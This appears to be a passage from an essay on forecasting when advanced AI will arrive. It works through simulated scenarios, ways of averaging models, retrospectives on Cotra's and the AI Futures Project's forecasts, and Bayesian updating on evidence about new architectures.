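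Using a single best guess for some inputs saves time. Cotra did this for the rate at which compute gets cheaper and the rate at which algorithms improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn argued that this made her model overconfident, because both rates are uncertain and can change over time.

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) uses a "later of" formula much like the one above. Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain and running it as a computer program. It needs powerful enough hardware, a way to scan a brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, so it arrives when the last of these does. Sandberg simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with randomly drawn values for how detailed the emulation had to be, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future path of computing prices, and the dates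 when the scanning and the neuroscience would be ready.

The median date was 2064, and half of the successful scenarios fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware came last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg thinks which one comes last matters a great deal. If hardware comes last, people will see emulations of small animals years before a human one is possible. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could come suddenly after a long apparent stagnation, and there would already be enough compute to run a huge number of emulations.

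In another 20% of scenarios, emulation never arrived because computing levelled off before it was powerful enough. The median of 2064 excludes those scenarios. With an older dataset on computing prices, 51% of scenarios failed, yet the median for the rest was 2059, five years earlier. Including these failures would make the median "never", because more than half of the scenarios have no date. A forecaster therefore has to state whether a median covers all scenarios or only the successful ones.

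The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that an early version of the model fitted computing prices with a curve that must level off at a permanent floor. In Sandberg's fit, prices approached that floor by about 2040. Sandberg later also tried a curve without a floor. He warned that the simulation mostly combines his own guesses, although it makes them explicit so that other people can change them.

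### An example with 27 branches

A small version of such a simulation is simple enough to do by hand. It uses three illustrative values for each of three inputs and treats all 27 combinations as equally likely.

The gaps in compute are 1, 5 and 9 orders of magnitude, which close in 2028.0, 2034.3 and 2047.7. The waits for an idea as big as the transformer are 1.8, 9 and 45 years. They come from applying the Lindy rule to the transformer, now nine years old, and are the medians of the lower, middle and upper thirds of the distribution. The lags are 2, 5 and 10 years.

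| Wait + lag | Idea developed | Arrival if the gap is 1 | Arrival if the gap is 5 | Arrival if the gap is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 + 2 | 2030.8 | 2030.8 | 2034.3 | 2047.7 |
| 1.8 + 5 | 2033.8 | 2033.8 | 2034.3 | 2047.7 |
| 1.8 + 10 | 2038.8 | 2038.8 | 2038.8 | 2047.7 |
| 9 + 2 | 2038.0 | 2038.0 | 2038.0 | 2047.7 |
| 9 + 5 | 2041.0 | 2041.0 | 2041.0 | 2047.7 |
| 9 + 10 | 2046.0 | 2046.0 | 2046.0 | 2047.7 |
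| 45 + 2 | 2074.0 | 2074.0 | 2074.0 | 2074.0 |
| 45 + 5 | 2077.0 | 2077.0 | 2077.0 | 2077.0 |
| 45 + 10 | 2082.0 | 2082.0 | 2082.0 | 2082.0 |

The median is 2047.7. Four of the 27 branches, or 15%, give dates before 2035, and a third give dates after 2070. Using only the middle values in the formula gives 2041, almost seven years before the median. The median is later because the architecture needs both the idea and the compute, so a large compute gap can delay it even if the idea comes early, while a small gap can't make up for a long wait for the idea.

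Compute is the last requirement to be met in eight of the 27 branches. In the other 19, the idea arrives last, and by then developers may have far more compute than they need. For example, if the gap is one order of magnitude and the idea is ready in 2038, they have about 100,000 times the required amount.

Fixing one input at a time shows which ones deserve more research.

| What varies | Median | Before 2035 | After 2070 |
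|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | 2047.7 | 15% | 33% |
| Compute gap fixed at 5 orders | 2041.0 | 22% | 33% |
| Lag fixed at 5 years | 2047.7 | 22% | 33% |
| Wait fixed at 9 years | 2046.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Wait fixed at 1.8 years | 2038.8 | 44% | 0% |

Knowing the compute requirement exactly could move the median by several years, but it would not change the late dates, which all come from the 45-year wait. If someone found the idea in 1.8 years, the latest possible date would be 2047.7. With these waits and lags, the median is 2041 even if existing hardware is enough, as Steven Byrnes thinks, and it is the same for a compute gap of five orders of magnitude.

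The example is too coarse to justify giving dates to a decimal place. Six branches share the date 2047.7, so the median would stay there even if the weights changed quite a lot. The example also understates the spread of late dates, because the Lindy rule gives a one in six chance of a wait longer than 45 years.

Hanson's objection to Sandberg's model applies here too. If growth in compute stopped in 2045, the gap of nine orders of magnitude would never close, and nine branches would have no date. Counting those branches as "never" would move the median from 2047.7 to 2074, but the chance of arrival before 2035 would still be 15%. An assumption about the 2040s can therefore move the median by decades without affecting the early part of the forecast, which is a good reason to publish probabilities for several dates.

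### Adding the current approach

The example so far covers only the new architecture. Now suppose that the current approach has a mixture weight of 60% and that, if it gets there first, it arrives in 2029, 2032 or 2038 with equal probability. The new architecture has the other 40%. The chance of advanced AI by the start of 2035 is then

0.60 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 4/27 = 46%

| Weight on the current approach | By 2035 | By 2040 | After 2070 |
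|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 23% |
| 60% | 46% | 72% | 13% |

Halving the weight on the current approach from 60% to 30% lowers the chance by 2035 by 16 percentage points and the chance by 2040 by 21. The median moves only from 2038 to 2039, because several branches cluster around those years, so two forecasters could publish almost the same median and still disagree a great deal about the next eight years.

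Each route's mixture weight already includes the probability that it comes first, so the calculation doesn't compare the routes' dates. Strictly, the dates for each route should be the ones expected if that route comes first. For simplicity, the example uses all 27 dates for the new architecture, including some that would be too late for it to come first.

A forecaster can instead treat the 60% as the chance that the current approach would eventually succeed, and use the date of whichever route succeeds first in each simulation run. The chance by 2035 then rises to 49%, because the new architecture sometimes succeeds first when the current approach would have taken until 2038. The chance by 2040 stays at 72%. Either method works, but a forecaster who has already added the chance of overtaking to the new architecture's weight would count it twice by also taking the earlier date in each run.

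Some runs may have no successful route. The simulation should still count them in the total but give them no date. For example, if 10% of the new architecture's runs failed, its chance of arriving before 2035 would fall from 15% to 13%.

### Inputs that move together

Treating every combination as equally likely assumes that the inputs are independent, which is probably wrong. If we learned that the wait was short, we would probably change our estimate of the lag or the compute requirement.

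If AI becomes very good at research, it could find the idea sooner, speed up its development and reduce the compute it needs. Suppose the three inputs always move together, so that the shortest wait comes with the shortest lag and the smallest gap. Then only three of the 27 branches remain, with dates of 2030.8, 2041 and 2082. The chance of arrival before 2035 rises from 15% to 33%, and the median falls to 2041. A third of the probability still falls after 2070.

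Positive correlation between the inputs makes early arrival more likely, because early arrival requires all of them to be favourable. If the inputs are independent, a large compute gap often delays arrival even when the idea is found early.

The inputs could also move in opposite directions. A close relative of the transformer might be easy to find but need a lot of compute, while an algorithm like the brain's might be very hard to find but run on hardware people already own. If the shortest wait always comes with the largest gap and the longest wait with the smallest, no branch arrives before 2035, whatever the lag. The median stays at 2047.7. So with the same range for each input, the chance of arrival before 2035 can be anywhere from 0% to 33%, depending on which values go together.

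The simulation can first choose a kind of idea at random, then draw its wait, lag and compute requirement from ranges that suit it. For a brain-like algorithm, for instance, it would use long waits and small gaps. A second random draw can set how much AI helps with research, which shortens both the wait and the lag.

Published models include only some of these links. Sandberg gave scanning and neuroscience the same starting date but otherwise let them progress separately, even though better scans would probably speed up neuroscience. He acknowledged the omission.

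The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* links the speed at which AI improves at coding to the speed at which it improves at research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments. Partly as a result, early dates tend to come with fast progress afterwards. The model also estimates how quickly improvements in research taste alone would make AI research accelerate once it was fully automated. This acceleration was at least as fast as in an earlier model by the same authors in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where AI surpassed the best human coders in 2027.

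Daniel Kokotajlo isn't sure that this link is right. He notes that if automation comes late, huge amounts of compute will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to succeed will probably use it inefficiently, so progress could then be extremely fast. The same could happen in the 27-branch example when the idea arrives long after the compute. The spare compute should shorten the lag, so a 45-year wait should probably come with a ten-year lag less often than with a two-year one. Removing some of the longest lags would make the latest dates a few years earlier, but they would still be in the 2070s.

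The routes also depend on each other. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander expects companies to turn to new paradigms only when language models stall. If so, a stall in 2029 might lead to an earlier discovery of a new paradigm, while continued improvement until 2040 without reaching advanced AI could delay it. But in the second case, researchers would have much better AI to help them search.

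### Averaging models that disagree

Forecasters often have several complete models instead of one model with several routes, and must decide how to average them. For a review of timeline forecasts as of 2022, eight Epoch AI staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought it was that each model's assumptions and methods were essentially right.

| Model | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
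|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 28% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions, based on past changes in economic growth | 16% | 8% | 21% |
| Median Group's count of insights | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Sandberg's brain emulation | 3% | 25% | 88% |

Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each model and took a weighted average of the probabilities for each date. This linear average gave a 10% chance of transformative or general AI by 2032, a median of 2089 and a 90th percentile in the year 3022. Cotra's model had half the weight and a median of 2052, but the combined median came 37 years later because three of the other models had most of their probability after 2100.

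The median is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. The combined chance rises from 27% in 2050 to 54% in 2100, or about half a percentage point a year, so changing it by five percentage points would move the median by about nine years.

The argument for a linear average is the same as for mixture weights. If exactly one set of assumptions is right, the overall probability is

P(by year t) = sum of P(assumptions i) × P(by year t, given assumptions i)

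This fits the split between the current approach and a new architecture, but it fits the five models less well. Davidson's priors deliberately ignore most of the evidence about AI, while Cotra's anchors use some of it, so the two aren't mutually exclusive. The weights on the five models are better understood as how much to trust each one.

Epoch AI combined five forecasts based on people's judgement using a different rule, the geometric mean of odds. This rule converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), averages their logarithms and converts the result back. Epoch AI changed rules because an expert's overall forecast already reflects many arguments, so the forecasts are different readings of partly shared evidence and not separate hypotheses. Another advantage is that if a new fact doubles everyone's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, so updating before or after combining the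 forecasts gives the same result.

The combined judgement forecast had a median of 2045. The 2045 and 2089 figures combine different forecasts, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the rule.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against averaging log odds, even for experts' forecasts. It considers two experts who give an event a 10% and a 1% chance, when you have no idea which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives about 3.2%. The difference grows when one forecast is extreme. If one expert says 50% and another says one in a million, averaging the probabilities gives 25%, but averaging the log odds gives 0.1%. An estimate that low is sensible if the second expert knows something important, but dangerous if that expert is merely overconfident.

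Averaging odds can give absurd answers when the estimates are for separate routes. In the earlier example, the current approach has a 100% chance of having arrived by 2040 if it is the route that succeeds. A 100% chance means infinite odds, so the combined chance is 100% even if the current approach has a weight of only 1%. A linear average of the probabilities gives 72% if that weight is 60%, and about 30% if it is 1%.

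Averaging the dates themselves is also a mistake. If two equally likely routes would arrive in 2030 and 2080, the average date is 2055, when neither would arrive.

Epoch AI warns that the combined dates depend on the weights given to the models, and even more on the aggregation method. For the probability by 2050, however, the weights matter more. With the 2050 probabilities in the table, a linear average gives 29% (the 27% figure comes from the fitted curves) and averaging the odds gives 24%. But one staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 83%, which results in a probability of about 41%, and another gave it 14%, which results in 16%. A forecaster who publishes a combined estimate should therefore also publish the separate models and their weights.

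### Allowing for what the model omits

A simulation covers only the uncertainties its builders included, so many forecasters adjust its output by judgement to allow for the rest. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives dates with and without such adjustments for a superhuman coder, an AI better at coding than the best human engineers at an AI company. In its more detailed model, the medians from three separate sets of estimates were 2028, 2027 and 2032 before adjustment for outside factors, and 2030, 2028 and 2033 afterwards.

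Eli Lifland made a similar adjustment in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* for a milestone called Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of a company building AGI. He moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Besides data bottlenecks, his main reason was that the model probably had unknown limitations and mistakes. He had allowed more for such problems in the previous model and was glad he did, because he later found that it had predicted progress that was too fast.

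Most of Lifland's adjustment is to the late end of his range. Pushing every date back by a year and a half would have put the 90th percentile at about 2064, but he put it 21 years later. This makes sense if the model is roughly right in most cases but could be completely wrong in a few.

Kokotajlo pushed all of his dates back by a year, which moved his median for Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030. He also widened the range in both directions and kept a 6% chance that AGI wouldn't exist even in 2050. He gave some weight to his intuition that Automated Coder was less than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model. Both men have since revised their forecasts.

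A forecaster can make this allowance explicit by mixing the simulation's result with a vaguer forecast. In the example with a 60% weight on the current approach, the simulation gives a 46% chance by 2035. Someone who trusts the simulation 80%, and would otherwise guess a 20% chance, should report 0.8 × 46% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 41%.

Lifland's reasons for later dates don't automatically apply to a forecast about new architectures. If the forecaster overlooks a requirement, such as a new kind of chip, the estimate for that route will be too early, but if there is a route that nobody thought of, the overall forecast will be too late. Both omissions are likely with an undiscovered architecture, so widening the range is easier to justify than moving all of it in one direction. An allowance also shouldn't include anything already in the formula. For example, if the simulation has a date for when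 the data will be ready, adding a year for data bottlenecks counts them twice.

Kokotajlo's idea of giving new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope is another way to allow for something a model omits. He doesn't give any numbers, but an example shows how it would work. Suppose the current approach is five orders of magnitude short of advanced AI and gains half an order a year, so it needs ten years. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each year of a new paradigm that doubles this speed. If the new paradigm comes after s years, the total time is

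s + (5 − 0.5s)/1 = 5 + 0.5s years

The median time to arrival falls from 10 years to 8.3. There is a 34% chance of arrival within seven years and a 35% chance that the new paradigm doesn't come in time to help. The trend bends suddenly in each simulated future, but the date of the bend is uncertain, so the probability of arrival rises gradually.

This method works when a new paradigm speeds up progress that the current approach would have made anyway. If the current approach might level off short of the goal, the forecaster needs a separate method, because progress would then stall until the new idea arrives.

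Alexander thinks even this may not require a separate calculation. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that a new paradigm will most likely start where language models stop working and continue at the same rate, so extrapolating language models' progress could give about the right date even if they never become AGI. In the two-route example, both routes would then have dates close to 2029, 2032 and 2038, and choosing a weight of 60% or 30% would hardly matter. But this shortcut works only if a replacement is ready soon after language models stall, and the Lindy rule's median wait is nine years.

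Assuming a constant yearly chance also makes very late dates unlikely. At 10% a year, a new paradigm is 65% likely within ten years and more than 99% likely within 50. The Lindy rule with s = 9 also gives a 10% chance in the first year, but the yearly chance then falls as the search continues without success, so a new paradigm is 53% likely within ten years and 85% likely within 50. A forecaster who thinks the missing idea could be very hard to find should let the yearly chance fall in the same way.

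## Checking the forecast and revising it

Some of the best-known compute-based forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. They concern the current approach, but a forecast for a new architecture could easily repeat their mistakes.

### Why Bio Anchors was late

Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040, and most of the debate in 2026 is about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten. Her largest mistake was about the speed of progress. She and Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year, while Epoch AI's data and projections put the growth at 10.7×. (By coincidence, 3.6× is also Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone.)

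Both forecasts predicted spending and computing prices fairly well. They left out the growing length of training runs, but this omission made only a small difference. They badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%.

Cotra based that figure mainly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), who rebuilt six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, the landmark model of 2012, to reach the same accuracy. The compute required therefore halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7× a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can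 differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet's accuracy was an easy task.

A simple calculation shows how much each error mattered. In Cotra's model, effective compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, and her figures imply that physical compute would grow about 2.8× a year.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
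|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's figures | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, without Cotra's reduction | 4.7× | 18.0 |
| Algorithms improve 3.0× a year | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Physical compute also grows at Epoch AI's rate | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Cotra's reduction cost her between three and four years, and relying on an easy task cost about five more. (Her median was later than the first row implies because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

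Marius Hobbhahn complained that she had entered this rate as a single number. If she had instead treated gains of 1.3×, 2× and 3× a year as equally likely, the twelve orders would take 21.6, 16.1 or 13.1 years, and the chance of covering them within 15 years would be a third instead of zero. Her published model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. The blogger Nostalgebraist came close to finding the problem. He argued that her elaborate model depended on only one or two inputs. He concentrated on Moore's law, which turned out not to matter much, but he also noted how little evidence she had for algorithmic progress.

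In 2025, John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, and the forecast date moved from about 2040 to about 2030. Crox made two changes. He used faster growth rates, which alone moved the date only to late 2034. He also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the estimated training requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP. He admitted that this percentage was hard to ground in data. So a large part of the ten-year shift came from a new guess about how much compute advanced AI needs, which Cotra's anchors were supposed to estimate.

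### Were the anchors right?

Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. If we remove them and keep only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days, her result barely changes. This could mean she weighted the anchors sensibly, or that she was lucky.

The horizon is hard to check. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's horizons of seconds, hours and years with METR's measurements and suggests that AI might need to handle tasks of weeks or months, in which case all three would be off by at least a factor of ten. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience the model needs to get one useful training example. A model could learn from frequent feedback and still complete a task that takes a person a month, so METR's results don't show which horizon is right.

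The date when advanced AI arrives will be a better test. If effective compute grew 10.7× a year from GPT-3's level in 2020, it would reach about 10^30 FLOP in 2027 and 2×10^34 in 2031. Cotra's distribution is centred near 3×10^34, so arrival in 2031 would fit her anchors very well, and arrival in 2027 would mean that the centre was more than four orders of magnitude too high. But she allowed five orders of magnitude for error on several anchors, so almost any date in the next decade would be compatible with them.

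An accurate date would also be weak evidence that the anchors were sound, because at this speed an error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by only three years. It would provide little evidence about a candidate architecture, because the effective compute in this test includes years of improvements to transformers.

### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times since it published AI 2027 in April 2025. It moved its dates later and then earlier, and also changed its headline milestone.

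| Revision | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder moves from January 2027 to December 2031, with every input at its median | A rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland | New data, and for Kokotajlo a lower bar |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Two new methods of extrapolation |
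| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher becomes likely in 2027; Kokotajlo had given it 50% before 2029 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Most of the December 2025 revision came from correcting and extending the model and very little from new data, though someone who saw only the headline might have attributed it to disappointing AI progress. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, about two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. The old model had ignored that research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and a bug had exaggerated how much the systems between today's AI and a superhuman coder would help. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did counting the compute that experiments need. Revised inputs added the last year, including 0.6 years because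 measured progress was slower than the team had expected.

By contrast, the April revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), used METR's new version of its time-horizon test and results for three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. He based this on his judgement of Claude Opus 4.6, which had impressed him, rather than on a measurement. With a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

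The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts from company revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The team extrapolated the uplift minus one, so that no help counts as zero. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that the current uplift was 2×, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of about 20×. Growing from 1 to 19 on this measure takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current uplift were only 1.2×, it would take 33 months. He was encouraged that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave him similar dates, but the three forecasts are not fully independent because he chose the inputs for all of them.

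In August, the authors also clarified that their dates assume developers go as fast as they technically can. Only some of them had assumed this before, so the earlier dates combined forecasts made on different assumptions. A clarification like this can change a forecast even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They estimated that AI's own contribution had sped up progress by 1.7×. In August, all their forecasts, even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give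 a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

One method was to keep the existing model, run it many times, and discard every simulated history that didn't show a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining runs was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2× speed-up in May made the date later, because the remaining runs accelerated less sharply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

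Filtering is a sound way to use new evidence, but when the evidence is this surprising, the remaining runs come from the edge of the original distribution. They also all share the model's structure, so filtering can't correct that structure if it is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

The measurement is also uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3× to 3×, and tentatively guessed that AI deserves 80% of the credit for the increase. If the true speed-up is 1.3×, that share would put AI's contribution at about 1.24×, which would have been much less of a shock. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting,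 and thinks many are only now making changes that earlier evidence already justified.

In a forecast about new architectures, this revision mainly changes the expected time until one is discovered. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could start looking for a replacement for the transformer long before people would find one. Its arrival would also make the current approach more likely to reach advanced AI first.

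The team also graded its AI 2027 scenario directly, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. The estimate ranged from 58% to 84% depending on how they averaged the original predictions. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about 41 months at 58% of the scenario's pace and 29 months at 84%.

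### How other forecasters did

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's own forecasts included some of the larger misses. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, but researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher had expected AI to solve such a problem around 2054. Todd did better at forecasting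 the length of software tasks AI could complete. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high, though he thinks the result will still fall within his range.

He blames two mistakes for many of his misses. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that at low scores, steady progress can mean repeated doubling. A model that has gone from 2% to 4% may next go to 8% rather than 6%.

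In a survey about AI in 2025, Epoch AI found much smaller errors than Todd's comparison would suggest. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where AI beat the forecast by 20 percentage points. On average, these forecasters were also too cautious.

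None of these results tests a forecast about an unmeasured architecture. Nearly every question was about how far the current approach would get on a known measure within about two years. The misses also aren't independent, since one faster trend can produce errors on a dozen benchmarks. The misses are a good reason to put more weight on the current approach, but they don't show that new architectures arrive sooner than people expect. If anything, forecasters have expected them too soon. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that transformers would lose their lead in language by January 2027 at 28%, and a year later they put it at only 2%.

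In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically and independently replicated Cotra's or Davidson's compute-based models, or tried hard to find flaws in them. They also warn that modest changes in the biological estimates can move Cotra's dates by decades. Crox's recalculation is useful, but he put new numbers into Davidson's model and kept its equations. In a real replication, another team would build its own model to answer the same question, without copying the original structure, and check whether it gave similar dates.

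### A checklist

These checks catch many of the mistakes that a forecast for a new architecture is likely to contain.

- Look for inputs with no stated range, and rerun the forecast with each one at half and twice its value. If the date moves by more than the published uncertainty, the published range is too narrow. This would have exposed Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress.
- Check whether the forecast credits the architecture with efficiency gains that it never had. Suppose someone discovers an architecture in 2036, and the forecast applies algorithmic gains of 3× a year from 2027. By the time of the discovery, the forecast has already made the architecture almost 20,000 times more efficient.
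- See whether the same uncertainty appears twice. If an idea has a 30% chance of never working, its route should keep 70% of its probability. A forecaster who subtracts the 30% once in the mixture weight and again in the compute estimate leaves it with 49%.
- Find out what produces the latest dates. With the Lindy rule, the longest wait in the 27-branch example was 45 years because the count started with the transformer. Starting with modern deep learning in 2010 would make it 80 years, and the latest dates would move from around 2080 to after 2100. If one arbitrary choice can do that, the forecast's 90th percentile has little meaning.
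- Make sure that an old forecast and its replacement predict the same thing. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### What should move the forecast

It is best to decide in advance which observations would change the forecast, because an unwelcome result is easy to explain away afterwards. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would take AI revenue at least quadrupling in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and revenue no more than doubling as evidence for later ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers track progress under the current approach, so a candidate architecture needs separate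 ones.

A first scaling curve over several orders of magnitude should change the forecast more than any other early result, because it ends the discovery wait for that candidate and replaces much of the guesswork about compute. If the anchors ranged from 10^23 to 10^41 FLOP and the curve implies 10^27, the date should move earlier. If the curve flattens well above the target error, the date should move later, at least for that version of the design. The forecast should change little if nobody knows how the measured error relates to useful abilities, or if several formulas fit the points equally well.

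If the candidate beats an equally well-tuned transformer, and its lead grows with compute, the forecaster should raise the mixture weight of the new architecture. The overall date may barely change. If the forecaster already expects the current approach to succeed in 2029, a better one can bring the date forward only slightly. If the candidate loses, the result should count mostly against the version tested.

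Replication by another group deserves more weight than a second good result from the inventors, who would probably repeat any mistake in their baseline or data. Weak results also tend to fail when other groups test them. HRM looked much less novel once other teams had replaced its special structure with an ordinary transformer. If independent groups can't reproduce an advantage, the forecast for that candidate should go back most of the way to where it started.

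When a laboratory commits a large run to a candidate, the forecast date should usually move earlier. The laboratory may have seen good results that it hasn't published, and the forecast no longer needs to allow time for finding a company willing to provide the chips. But companies also spend money because they fear that a rival will get ahead, as Sarma and colleagues point out about AI investment in general. The size of the run also matters, because a run of 10^25 FLOP would extend the scaling curve a long way, whereas a funding announcement adds no data to it.

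A stall in the current approach would make that route less likely to work, but it would also send researchers and money towards new ideas. In the earlier example with two routes, the current approach had a weight of 60% and the chance of advanced AI by 2035 was 46%. If a stall halved that weight and nothing else changed, the chance would fall to 30%. If researchers also found the right new idea in 1.8 years, the new architecture's own chance by 2035 would rise from 15% to 44%, and the total would be 51%. That second case is optimistic, and it assumes the stall doesn't change the current approach's dates, so a stall should normally move the forecast later. The shift should be smaller if promising candidates already have scaling curves.

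One disappointing model does not show that progress has stalled. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, suggested watching whether larger models still brought broad improvements and whether spending on data centres kept growing. Both are more informative than a single benchmark. The essay also predicted that reaching AGI within three or four years would take at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models. The frequency of breakthroughs is a less reliable sign for the current approach, because progress can also speed up when companies put far more compute into an existing method.

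### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives the size of a change as well as its direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate has a 10% chance of working, meaning that it could reach advanced AI at an affordable scale. Its inventors then publish a tuned comparison over four orders of magnitude, in which the candidate's lead over the transformer grows. The forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing such a result if the candidate works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The updated probability is

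(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 40%

Another group now repeats the experiment. Given the first result, the forecaster expects the replication to succeed with 80% probability if the candidate works and 30% if it doesn't. The second number is higher than the original 10% because both groups might use the same flawed baseline or test. If the replication succeeds, the probability becomes

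(0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 64%

If it fails, the probability drops to 16%. A forecaster who treated the two experiments as independent and used 60% and 10% again would get 80% after a success, which is too confident.

To turn this into a forecast of advanced AI, suppose that a working candidate has a 50% chance of getting there by 2035 and that all other routes together have a 40% chance. If these chances are independent and p is the probability that the candidate works, the overall chance by 2035 is

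1 − 0.60 × (1 − 0.50p)

| Evidence so far | Chance that the candidate works | Chance of advanced AI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No curve | 10% | 43% |
| A good first curve | 40% | 52% |
| A good first curve and a successful replication | 64% | 59% |
| A good first curve and a failed replication | 16% | 45% |

The candidate's chance of working rises more than sixfold, but the overall forecast rises by only 16 percentage points, because the other routes already had a good chance and even a working candidate might not be ready by 2035.

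The result depends most on the 10% chance that a candidate that doesn't work will still produce a good curve. Suppose the inventors tried 20 versions and published only the best. If each version of a failed candidate has an independent 10% chance of producing a good curve, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. A candidate that works would almost certainly produce a good curve in 20 attempts too. The published curve would then raise the chance that the candidate works from 10% to only about 11%.
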